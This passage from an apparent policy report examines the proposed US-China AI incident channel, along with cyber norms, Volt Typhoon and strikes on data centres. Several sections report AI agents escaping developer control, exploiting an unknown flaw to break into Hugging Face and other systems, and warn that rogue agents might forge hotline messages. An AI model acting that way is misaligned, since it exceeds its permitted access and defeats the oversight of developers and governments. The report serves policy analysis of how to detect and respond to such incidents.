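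The American and Chinese announcements are almost the same, and their differences fit in a table. The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording is the State Council's, and it also appears in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

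| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

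"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to CBS News, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese officials who wrote Beijing's text evidently did not feel bound by this. Superintelligence as most researchers define it doesn't exist yet, so an "SI incident" in that sense could not happen. The administration plainly means AI in general, so the confusion is unlikely to do harm by itself. But duty officers deciding whether an event belongs on the channel will need one definition, agreed in both languages.

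Both governments describe the channel as something they have yet to set up. It is seventh on the Chinese list of eight results. Nobody has published a signed agreement on the channel, so for now it is a political commitment that either side could drop without breaking a treaty.

Three days after the summit, a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing had given way. The reporter said that China had long called for broad rules on AI, but the new arrangement looked closer to what the Americans preferred, which was something limited, such as warnings between particular parties. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to *China's foreign ministry on the China-US AI dialogue*, published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). His answer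 suggests that Beijing sees the bilateral channel as a useful addition to the UN. That may help the channel survive, since China doesn't have to win an argument about global rules before using it.

### Did the promised talks take place?

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. It was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he did not commit to slowing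 AI development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said that this meeting would advance the dialogue, and afterwards he described the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. It is unclear how much the two sides committed to by agreeing to "guardrails". On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two presidents as at odds, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes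 linger*, found the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

At the beginning of December there was still no public confirmation that officials had held the November dialogue or that the channel was open. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) treated the talks as still to come. A week later, the Chinese news outlet Caixin also described them as set for November, in a photo caption above Gilad Abiri's opinion article *What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?* (2026). Officials may have met quietly, or may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. If neither is true, they have missed both versions of the deadline.

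The delay matters because the November talks were supposed to deal with the details. *What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?*, by Yuyuan Tantian, cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems at the next meeting. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to Chinese state television that Beijing often uses to hint at officials' thinking.

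### What would count as an incident?

The hardest part is defining which events oblige a government to send a message. The table applies some invented rules to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, an imaginary break-in at a Chinese ministry, and the Arizona data centre. "Report" means Washington would have to tell Beijing.

| Possible rule: report if... | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | An American company's agent breaks into a Chinese ministry | The Arizona data centre goes dark |
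|---|---|---|---|
| an AI system kills or badly injures people | No | No | No |
| an AI agent breaks into a computer in the other country | No | Report | No |
| a developer loses control of an advanced model | Report | Report | Only if an agent caused it |
| a major AI data centre fails without explanation | No | No | Report |

A rule based on deaths is the easiest to apply, but it covers none of the three cases. A rule based on loss of control covers both break-ins, but it would require a government to report an embarrassing failure that may have harmed nobody abroad. American officials would resist telling Beijing every time an American company's test went wrong. The rule about data centres would require Washington, during a standoff, to reveal a weakness to the government it suspects.

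A duty to report therefore suits accidents better than suspected attacks. For a suspected attack, the two governments would instead need a right to ask a question and an expectation that the other side will answer it. Bessent's description doesn't settle whether the channel would cover suspected attacks. According to EconoTimes, he wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in something serious. The obvious case is a model that has escaped its developer's control, but a sabotaged training run also involves a model, and on that reading the Americans could use the channel in the Arizona case. The word for "incident" in Caixin's caption is *shijian*, which can mean almost any event and doesn't imply an accident.

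The usefulness of a reporting deadline also depends on when it starts. OpenAI told the Australians about the Medicare breach 29 days after its security team had documented it. A deadline of 24 hours after discovery would have brought the news four weeks earlier, but 24 hours after the breach would have been useless because nobody at the company had noticed it by then.

No channel between governments can be faster than the reporting inside each country. California passed a law in 2025 that gives large AI developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident. Chinese officials might therefore learn of a failure at home within an hour, while their American counterparts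 would still be waiting for a company to report to California.

### Who would answer, and what could they know?

Neither government has named the office that would run the channel or, according to EconoTimes, said publicly what would happen after an alert. Treasury officials have led the talks for the American side, but finding out why a cooling plant stopped is work for cybersecurity agencies, intelligence agencies and engineers. In China, the commerce ministry, the internet regulator, the public security ministry and the armed forces could all have a claim to run it. The channel would be of little use if the officer who receives a question had to spend six hours finding the right ministry.

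Response deadlines would have to allow for officials not yet knowing what happened. The rules for the older defence telephone link give the other side 24 hours to answer and let it refuse, which is too slow for a runaway agent. But a government that must give a full answer within an hour may give a wrong one, as Washington would have done in mid-July if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company. A better rule might require an automatic receipt within minutes, a first answer within a few hours that also lists what officials have not yet checked, and corrections as they learn more. A first answer such as "We ordered no operation, and three companies have not yet answered us" is much better than a flat denial, because later findings are less likely to contradict it.

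The example shows why the channel has to involve AI companies, which run the models, keep the logs, and can switch the agents off. Without a quick link to them, the government offices at both ends would lack the information and control they need to respond quickly. But the companies' lawyers will worry that any message sent to a foreign government could be used as evidence against the companies.

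Downloadable models make this harder still. The best ones are Chinese, and anyone can run a copy on a rented server. If such a copy broke into an American power company, its Chinese developer might have no logs, because the agent never ran on the developer's machines. Beijing could truthfully answer that the model was Chinese and that nobody in China knew who was running it. Brookings lists open-source models among the issues the two governments need to address early, and an incident channel gives them a practical reason to do so.

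### Proposals for a better channel

Several people had proposed something similar before the governments did. In June 2024, a few weeks after the Geneva talks, Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, told the two countries to look to the past for ideas. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, has also called for a hotline. Designing the channel is harder. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the two governments to agree on contact points, emergency procedures and classes of incident. Yuyuan Tantian's list for November is similar but somewhat more demanding. It covers which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report and how fast, what information it must share, and what should happen if it stays silent.

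Sorting incidents into classes would let officials settle minor cases without involving senior leaders. A stolen password traced to an AI agent could go to technical staff, who would exchange network addresses and times. An agent spreading through hospital networks could go to duty officers authorized to contact a minister at any hour. The 2013 arrangement between Washington and Moscow had similar levels for hacking. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also put a shared way of defining urgent safety concerns near the top of its agenda for the September talks.

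Yuyuan Tantian also argues that regular reports are useful outside emergencies, because without them nobody collects the cases needed to learn how such failures develop. Airlines and regulators improved flight safety in much the same way, by learning from reported cases. A government that has seen many reports of AI agents leaving their test environments will be slower to conclude that a new case is an attack.

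In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that draws on the maritime agreement of 1998. From that agreement's record, they conclude that the two countries keep talks going when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something from attending. The agreement is an imperfect model for a crisis because it provides for meetings but not urgent calls, and China cancelled those meetings in 2022. The officers did later return to the meetings, which has not happened with the Geneva talks.

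Kelly and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, likewise want the US and China to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The institute has also spent years on CATALINK, a project to build a communications system that keeps working when ordinary networks fail. The design combines a simple messaging device with a network that can send short messages by several routes. Its hardware and software would be open to inspection, so a government would not have to trust a device its rival built. This would answer the fear of some players in RAND's exercise that rogue agents might forge messages. The institute's *Lost Signals* (Murphy, 2026) revisits whether leaders can still trust nuclear hotlines now that newer technologies threaten them.

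Crisis communication between Washington and Beijing has usually failed for reasons other than equipment. In 1999 and 2023, the line worked but Chinese leaders chose not to use it. A channel that could survive a nuclear war is worth having, but it would not solve that problem. The better argument for CATALINK is that officials would need a way to confirm that a message about a rogue AI agent was not sent by the agent itself.

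It would also be sensible to start with steps that take little effort. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* recommends a working group that begins with simple exchanges of information and moves on to technical cooperation. It also recommends involving experts from outside government, because both states are still recruiting people who understand the subject. Twice a year, each side could send the other a practice report of an invented incident and measure how long it takes to reach somebody who can answer. The first few results would probably be embarrassing, so it would be better to start these tests when there is no crisis.

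### How much is a denial worth?

Suppose American analysts put the chance of a Chinese attack at 20 per cent on the night the Arizona data centre goes offline. They ask Beijing through the channel, and Beijing denies it. The Americans know that a guilty government would probably deny it too. Suppose a guilty government would do so 90 per cent of the time, occasionally boasting or refusing to comment instead, while an innocent one would always deny it.

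In 1,000 such nights, China would be guilty on 200 and would deny the attack on 180 of those. It would be innocent on the other 800 and deny the attack every time. Of the 980 denials, 180, or about 18 per cent, would come from a guilty government. A denial on the call would therefore lower American suspicion only from 20 per cent to 18, which is too small a change for any president to stand down a fleet.

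Now suppose that Beijing sends evidence instead, such as a fault report from a data centre in Guizhou that uses the same cooling controller and shut down in the same way last month. American engineers can test their own controller for the fault by morning. Assume that an innocent government could supply evidence this good 80 per cent of the time, and a guilty one 20 per cent of the time, by luck or forgery. Evidence then arrives on 640 of the nights when China is innocent and 40 of the nights when it is guilty. If evidence arrives, the chance of guilt therefore falls to 40 in 680, or about 6 per cent.

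If *p* is the suspicion before the message, *g* the chance that a guilty state sends it and *i* the chance that an innocent one does, the suspicion afterwards is *pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*i*). The effect of the message depends on the ratio of *g* to *i*. This ratio is 0.9 for the bare denial, which barely changes the suspicion, and 0.25 for the evidence, which lowers it much more.

If the Americans expect evidence and none comes, suspicion rises from 20 per cent to 50, because 160 guilty nights and 160 innocent ones are left. An innocent China that happened to have nothing to send would look much worse than if nobody had asked. It is also generous to assume that an innocent government could supply good evidence 80 per cent of the time, because it is very hard to prove that one did not break into something. Suppose that an innocent government could do so only 30 per cent of the time, and a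 guilty one 7.5 per cent. The evidence would be just as convincing when it came, but its absence would raise suspicion only to about 25 per cent. The two governments would therefore be wise to agree beforehand on what kinds of evidence each can realistically provide, so that neither treats missing evidence as an admission of guilt.

The starting suspicion also makes a large difference. If American warships are already facing a Chinese exercise and the analysts begin with a 60 per cent estimate that they are under attack, a denial lowers it to 57 per cent and good evidence lowers it to 27. Even a 27 per cent chance of being under attack would keep any military on alert. If AI makes logs so easy to fake that a guilty government could produce convincing ones 60 per cent of the time, evidence lowers the original 20 per cent estimate only to 16. The most useful messages are those the receiving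 side can test on its own equipment.

The same formula applies to silence. Suppose Beijing ignores 70 per cent of calls when it is innocent and 80 per cent when it is guilty. An unanswered message then raises the probability of guilt only from 20 per cent to 22. If Beijing usually answers, ignoring 5 per cent of calls when innocent and 30 per cent when guilty, the same silence raises the probability to 60 per cent. A habit of answering therefore makes the channel far more informative. Chinese leaders might resist that habit, however, because it takes away the freedom to say nothing, which they have valued in past crises.

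### Could the channel do harm?

A government that has carried out a deliberate attack could use the channel to blame an AI agent. This may be the most serious objection to the channel, because runaway agents have made the excuse believable. Before 2026, a state caught inside a rival's power grid could hardly have claimed that software had broken in on its own. Now it could apologize through the channel within an hour and perhaps delay the victim's response by a day.

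A government that blames a runaway agent for an attack should therefore take on obligations. It could be required to name the company, get the agent switched off, preserve the logs and explain how to remove whatever the agent left behind. An honest government would want to do most of this anyway. These requirements would make lying harder, though not impossible, because a dishonest government would have to stop the attack, invent a company's records and keep them consistent under questioning. If the damage continued after the agent was supposedly off, the victim would have reason to doubt the report.

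Each side may also use the channel to collect intelligence. Some former American officials have argued for AI talks partly because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument suits an American audience but gives Beijing a reason to be wary. The worry applies in both directions. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and an honest report of such an escape to a rival government would give it a way into every computer with the same flaw. A sensible procedure would immediately share what the other side needs to protect itself, such as addresses to block and signs of infection, and hold back the details of the flaw until the software's maker has repaired it.

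Some American critics fear that talking will lead to limits. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels, which would not constrain American AI development, but warns against anything enforceable. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both later broken by signatories, also began with talk. A duty to warn about an escaped agent doesn't limit what a company may build, so the objection is weak against the channel Bessent describes. It is stronger against Yuyuan Tantian's version, in which a government that fails to report would face consequences. The likely compromise is a promise to report with no penalty for breaking it, and governments have often ignored such promises when the news was embarrassing.

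Bringing companies into the channel would be easier than building trust. Each government could require its leading developers to name a contact available at all hours, and could prevent a developer's prompt warning from being used against it in court. It could also let its developers talk directly to those in the other country. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened in July by comparing information about stolen passwords, and relaying that information through two governments would have taken longer. If an American AI agent had broken into Alibaba's systems instead, the quickest way to establish the facts would have been for Alibaba's engineers to talk to OpenAI's. Today, lawyers at either company would probably want government permission before anyone made that call.

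## What have states agreed about attacks on civilian networks, and do they comply?

Every UN member has accepted that states should not use hacking to damage each other's critical infrastructure. The commitment is voluntary, and compliance has been poor. Russian military hackers have cut off electricity in Ukraine. American agencies say Chinese hackers have spent years preparing to do similar damage in the United States, but China denies this. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise not to hack for trade secrets, which may have reduced Chinese hacking for a while.

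### The norms of 2015

In June 2015, officials from 20 governments, including the United States, China, Russia and Pakistan, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in computer networks. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists them. The norm that matters most for a crisis between nuclear powers is that a state should not carry out or knowingly support hacking that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. The United States had pushed for norms of this kind, and CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report* counts their adoption as an American success.

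Another norm protects emergency response teams, the specialists who help victims contain an attack and repair the damage. States should not harm the systems of another country's teams or use their own teams to attack anyone. The norm resembles an older rule that protects army medics as long as they don't fight.

Public reports of states attacking these teams are rare, perhaps because an attacker gains little. Compliance with the ban on misusing one's own team is harder to judge. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers writing for the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that some of these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, partly through the national response team. This gives foreign governments a reason not to tell the team about flaws, though it doesn't show that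 the team attacks anyone.

The infrastructure norm has large gaps. It covers only intentional damage, so it would not have applied if OpenAI's runaway agents had accidentally knocked out a Chinese power company. Under other norms on the list, China could have asked the United States to help stop the agents, and the United States should have responded. The infrastructure norm also doesn't clearly forbid breaking into a power company's network and waiting to attack. Because of the phrase about international law, it bans little that wasn't already illegal. The experts left this phrase out of their own summary, so the summary makes the norm sound broader than it is.

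### What "voluntary" means

The experts called the norms "voluntary, non-binding" and said they don't prohibit anything international law otherwise allows. A state that ignores a norm may still have broken a binding rule, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, which most governments think covers a cyberattack with effects like a bombing's. Other governments can use the norms mainly as an agreed standard for judging a state's actions.

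States have endorsed the list several times. According to a UN text in the Cyber Policy Portal, the General Assembly adopted a consensus resolution in December 2015 that called on all members to be guided by it. In another consensus report (United Nations, 2021), experts from 25 governments explained each norm in more detail and gave examples of critical infrastructure, including health care, energy and finance. A working group open to every member also endorsed the norms in 2021. Meyer (2026) reports in *Global Cyber Security* that a second working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, after four years of talks, and agreed to create a permanent body.

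The Global Mechanism is the first permanent UN forum on cybersecurity since discussions began in 1998, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. States use it to discuss threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries with weaker defences. It holds a full session every year and a review every five years. The first full session took place in New York in July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled meetings of the Mechanism's specialist groups for 7 to 11 December.

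The Global Mechanism can't investigate an attack or punish anyone, and it decides by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia can each block a decision. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian information security association, reports that Russia called for legally binding agreements and improvements to the UN's directory of contact points at the July session.

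The directory grew out of a proposal in the 2015 report and opened in May 2024. It lists officials whom other governments can contact about a serious cyber incident. A state can name a diplomat, a technical specialist or both, and UN staff send test messages to see who answers. The directory is useful for governments with no other link, but Washington and Moscow had already set up their own cyber links in 2013. It serves governments rather than companies, so OpenAI could not have used it to find the right person in Australia after the Medicare breach.

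### What the law adds in wartime

Once states are at war, they are bound by the law of armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones and aim only at military targets. They may not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military gain, and they must take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians.

The United States, China and Russia have disagreed about how the law of armed conflict applies to hacking. The United States says existing law already covers it. China and Russia have worried that discussing rules for cyberwar would make it seem acceptable, and this dispute helped cause a UN expert group to fail in 2017. In 2021 China and Russia accepted a statement that the law applies only in armed conflict, and everyone left the question of how it applies for further study.

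Russia wants a new treaty. American officials have long resisted one, partly because nobody could verify compliance and partly because they suspect Moscow of wanting to control what people say online. China has also backed new rules. Before the 2015 report, it joined Russia and four Central Asian states in proposing a code of conduct.

The American military's legal manual accepts attacks on things that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, a view most other governments reject. A Chinese planner could use this argument to call a large American AI company a legitimate target because of its importance to the American economy, even if it had no military customers.

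These disagreements matter less in a crisis short of war, because the law of armed conflict doesn't yet apply. If Chinese hackers shut down the Arizona data centre while the two navies were only watching each other, American lawyers would have to rely on the UN Charter, the rule against interfering in another state's affairs, and the voluntary norms.

### The promise not to steal trade secrets

Obama and Xi made a more specific promise in Washington on 25 September 2015, that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. They also welcomed the UN experts' report. The pledge did not cover sabotage or spying for national security, so it left American agencies free to continue most of what they did in China, since Washington has long said that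 it doesn't steal secrets for its companies.

In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye reported a steep fall in Chinese hacking. It tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It saw about 60 active intrusions by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't explain all of it.

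In February 2013 the security company Mandiant publicly traced a hacking group to a Chinese military unit, and in May 2014 American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. Xi's anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for military hackers to steal secrets on the side and sell them. Xi also reorganised the armed forces, and much of the spying moved to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to catch. In the summer of 2015 American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions, which would have embarrassed Xi just before his visit.

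The sanctions threat probably explains why Xi made the promise, and perhaps why the numbers stayed low afterwards. We can't tell from FireEye's count how far he kept it, because the count would also be low if hackers had learned to hide. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported that within a day of the announcement Chinese hackers were trying to break into American technology and drug companies.

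The improvement did not last. In November 2018, during Donald Trump's first trade war with China, a senior US National Security Agency official said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, who they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, with stealing secrets from dozens of companies. Beijing denied it. China seems to have kept the promise best while Xi wanted something from Washington and expected a penalty for breaking it.

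The pledge would also be hard to apply to a stolen AI model. If Chinese intelligence officers copied an American model and gave it to both a Chinese company and the Chinese military, Washington would call it commercial theft, while Beijing could privately regard it as ordinary spying.

### Volt Typhoon

American officials are now more worried about a Chinese campaign that steals very little. Microsoft and several governments exposed it in May 2023, and Microsoft named the hackers Volt Typhoon. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign to mid-2021 and notes that Microsoft had only medium confidence that its purpose was to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

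In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which says with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical equipment. The hackers had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the US mainland and in territories such as Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases, and had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

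The agencies based this judgment on what the hackers did after breaking in:

1. They studied a target's network and staff, then got in through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device.
2. They obtained an administrator's password and used it to reach the server that holds everyone's login details.
3. They copied those details and cracked the passwords elsewhere.
4. They looked for a way to the machines that control physical equipment.
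5. They then did almost nothing, apart from returning to steal fresh passwords. They seem to have taken the login files from one victim's servers three times in four years.

A spy would normally have copied more documents. In one case the hackers reached a control system and could have moved to another. CISA gives tampering with the cooling of server rooms as an example of possible damage, and cooling may be what failed in the Arizona case.

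The industrial security company Dragos found that the hackers were still attacking American utilities through 2025, and The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that some of the break-ins may never come to light. In October 2026 researchers at the telecoms company Lumen described how the hackers hide the origin of their traffic by routing it through a chain of hijacked home routers and other devices, which they can rebuild from different devices in under two minutes. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) says they have used this method since late 2023, and more heavily since the FBI disrupted an older network in early 2024. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, from telecoms and defence companies to water, energy and rail operators, and warns that this isn't a full count. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built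 another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities.

Chinese officials have consistently denied responsibility, blaming a criminal gang and accusing Washington of inventing the story. In August 2026 American authorities seized internet domains that they linked to another Chinese state-sponsored operation against critical infrastructure. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian as calling the accusation a smear without evidence.

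Chinese officials may have been franker in private. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that they had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Journal called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", as quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, but most of the Americans in the room took them as an admission. According to SecurityWeek, they concluded that the intrusions were meant to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan. The many articles about the meeting rely on this one report and its unnamed sources. If the report is right, the meeting served to convey a threat, much as the hotline did in 1967.

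Volt Typhoon doesn't clearly violate the infrastructure norm, because the agencies have described access and preparation rather than damage. Some of the targets might be lawful in wartime. A port in Guam that supplies American warships would be a much more plausible military target than a small water company on the mainland.

The campaign would also make it harder to find out why the Arizona data centre failed. Suppose investigators put the chance of a Chinese attack at 20 per cent, and then find Volt Typhoon's hackers in the network, where they would certainly be if China had attacked. If such hackers are present in only 2 per cent of comparable sites, finding them raises the chance of an attack to 93 per cent. If they are present in 30 per cent, it rises only to 45 per cent. Finding an intruder is therefore weaker evidence of an attack when China has already entered many networks, but a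 president under pressure might treat it as proof.

### China's case against the United States

Beijing accuses Washington of the same practice. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. Power grids, banks and telephone networks depend on accurate time, so tampering with it could do widespread damage. According to the ministry, the Americans began by stealing data from employees' phones in 2022 and later used 42 hacking tools on the centre's network. China's response team published a technical account, but outsiders have had little way to check it. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports Lin's complaint that the United States was preparing for future sabotage and had never answered the charge.

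The accusation is plausible but unproven. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that American hackers had placed potentially crippling code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. In January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off most of the lights in Caracas.

Each government therefore calls it dangerous when the other prepares to sabotage civilian networks, and neither publicly admits to doing so itself. Their public statements come fairly close to a shared rule, but neither has shown that it would give up its own access to the other's networks.

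### Russia's attacks on Ukraine

Russian hackers have already done the kind of damage that Volt Typhoon is supposedly preparing to do. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly told states to be guided by the new norms, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and left about 225,000 customers without power for several hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over this attack, another on Kyiv's grid in 2016, and the NotPetya malware of 2017. The White House estimated that NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage. Russia, which had helped write the norms, denied responsibility.

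The attacks continued after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. In December 2023 hackers wiped much of the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off some 24 million subscribers, many of them for days. Ukraine's security service blamed Russian military intelligence. Ukrainian hackers have attacked Russian networks too. In 2024 they destroyed data in a data centre linked to the Russian military, according to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026).

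Moscow denies the attacks, so it has not tried to justify them. It could argue that it has been fighting Ukraine since 2014 and that a power grid that supplies an army can be a military target, but that could hardly justify a program that spread to hospitals and shipping companies in other countries. Western governments responded to the attacks before 2022 mainly with public blame, criminal charges and sanctions, which evidently did not deter Russian leaders from continuing.

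### When is a data centre protected?

No UN norm mentions data centres specifically, but in peacetime the norms cover a data centre if its government regards it as critical infrastructure and it serves the public. Britain put data centres on its national list in September 2024. The American list has 16 broad sectors, including information technology, and doesn't specify which buildings count. A company training an unreleased AI model would have trouble showing that its data centre serves the public, because nobody outside the company is using the model yet.

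In wartime, a data centre is civilian unless it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a contract between the owner and the armed forces isn't enough, because the test depends on how the particular building is used. Future use also counts, but a vague possibility that an army might one day need the computers is too speculative. In case of doubt, attackers should presume that the building is civilian, a rule also found in the American military's manual.

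| What the data centre does | Does the 2015 norm protect it in peacetime? | Is it a lawful target in war? |
|---|---|---|
| Serves banks and hospitals | Yes, if its government counts it as critical | No |
| Trains a commercial AI model | Doubtful | No |
| Trained a model that an army now runs elsewhere | Doubtful | Not for that reason |
| Serves banks and analyses intelligence for an army | Yes, at least for the banking services | Yes, if destroying it brings a definite military advantage |
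| Works only for an army | Probably not | Yes, on the same condition |

Lawyers disagree most about data centres that serve both military and civilian customers. The United States and Israel hold that once part of an indivisible building is a military target, the whole building is, so an attacker doesn't have to weigh the loss of the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the attacker must count that loss as civilian harm and try to avoid it. Under the ICRC's view, an army that could achieve its aim by hacking the military servers might have to do that instead of firing a missile.

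Even the ICRC's approach gives cloud services limited protection. Just Security notes that mere inconvenience doesn't count as harm, so an attacker can ignore people losing access to their bank accounts unless that leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The loss of important medical services would count if the attacker could foresee it. But cloud companies rarely reveal which customers use which building, so the attacker may not know that a hospital depends on the one it targets. Lawyers also haven't settled whether destroying civilian data counts as damaging a civilian object.

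These rules make it hard to justify striking a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Fear of what a commercial model might do in a few years would not make its data centre a military target. In peacetime, an attacker would also have to show that the strike did not breach the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

### The strikes in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon's data centres with drones, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. Cloud companies divide a region into zones with separate power and keep copies of data in several, so that the failure of one zone causes little disruption. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, so this safeguard failed.

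Amazon reported that the strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power, and led to water damage from putting out the fires, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). In September the company gave up on restoring data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. Most of its customers in the Emirates had recovered by moving to other regions, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

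Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attacks and said Amazon was supporting the American military. Iranian state television said the Guards had struck to "identify the role" of the centres in enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security points out that the law requires an attacker to establish that role before the attack.

There is no public evidence that any army was using these buildings. The Pentagon requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, unless an official makes an exception. According to Just Security, any military use was more likely to involve running AI models close to the fighting, where delays matter, than storing data.

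Legal commentators lean towards calling Iran's strike unlawful, but they aren't unanimous. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at SIPRI, told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. Just Security's contributors decline to give a final verdict because the answer depends on who was using the servers and what Iran knew. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centres should never be lawful targets, which goes well beyond current law.

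Boulanin's reading seems better on the public evidence, because Iran has the burden of showing military use and has not done so. But the United States isn't in a strong position to build a norm on this case. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* mentions reports that American or Israeli forces hit a data centre in Tehran the same month. It also describes Iran's 31 March threat to attack a list of American companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

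*Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that attacks on civilian networks could spread a war. A cloud provider may run an army's work on servers in a neutral country, and an enemy that wants to stop that work may feel compelled to strike there. In a war over Taiwan, China might have to decide whether to strike an American company's servers in Singapore.

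Governments can reduce the danger by keeping military computing separate from civilian services, and the law obliges them to do so where feasible. South Korea built a separate data centre for its defence ministry. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained units to install on its bases. But armed forces like commercial clouds because they offer more computing power than most governments can build, and sharing is cheaper. By renting part of the Arizona site for intelligence analysis, the US Defense Department could have made the entire building, including the servers training a commercial model, a lawful target in a war with China under the US government's own interpretation of the law.

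## Could nuclear powers agree not to attack each other's AI systems?

Washington and Beijing could probably agree not to hack each other's nuclear command systems, because both would be in danger if the victim misread such an attack. Agreeing not to sabotage each other's AI development would be much harder, because some strategists believe the threat of sabotage deters a rival from racing to build superintelligence, and because a victim might take years to notice a violation. The two countries have made neither agreement so far.

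### Four possible promises

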